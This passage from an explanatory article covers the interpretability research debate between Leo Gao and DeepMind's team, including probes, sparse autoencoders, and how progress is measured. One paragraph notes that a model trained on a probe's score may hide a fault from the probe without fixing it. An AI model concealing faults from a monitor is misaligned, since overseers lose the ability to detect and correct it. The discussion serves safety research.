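Gao answered DeepMind four days later, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides only a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. A proper debugger shows the programmer many mistaken assumptions at once.

He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. If developers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to predict when it will stop working. This is a good reason for basic research, but it assumes that what researchers learn from small models will apply to later designs. DeepMind's team thinks much of what the field produces doesn't transfer well.

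If developers train a model using a probe's score, they may hide the fault from the probe without fixing it. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool. The commenter admits that this would take perhaps ten years of work, or a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two to five years therefore has less reason to choose it.

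Gao disputes the idea that progress in ambitious research can't be measured. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with predictions made from written explanations of its features and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures he knows, so the field has to use less strict ones.

Gao sees progress on those weaker measures. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour in a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, leaving out the MLP layers. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head). The comparison is uneven because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. His next aim is an interpretable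 model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

Basic research has produced some delayed benefits. Anthropic's attribution graphs, for example, still rely on a step from its work on toy models. But the graphs are incomplete, so they don't show that more work will lead to full understanding.

Nanda still sees value in partial understanding. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes" and wanted a portfolio of methods. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin explains that recognizing 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should still help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Olah had similarly argued in 2021 that catching only some faults would be worthwhile.

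### Where researchers stand in 2026

The two sides disagree less than their essay titles suggest. Nanda's team wants ambitious reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and would welcome a complicated method if it worked. Gao wants regular measurements and doesn't claim that his sparse models can replace commercial ones. Neither side claims that any current tool could certify a large model as safe.

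Nanda's team and Gao disagree about where the next researcher should work and how to judge the results. Nanda's team would judge every method by whether it helps with a task. Gao would also count a simpler or more faithful explanation as progress, even if nobody has a use for it yet. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* sides with Gao. A discussion of that essay argues that tests against simple methods reward whatever improves a score, which may not produce understanding. It cites Anthropic's natural language autoencoders as a method that falls short, because they can invent details and researchers can't trace an explanation back to the part of the activation that produced it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp is partly right but has missed something.

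Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, and in June 2026 its interpretability researchers called them "a valuable tool" for studying behaviour that matters to safety. The researchers typically start with records of a model doing something worrying and then look for the features that were active. Smith and colleagues still recommended a similar use when they cut back their own research, which was to investigate a mysterious failure after someone had noticed it.
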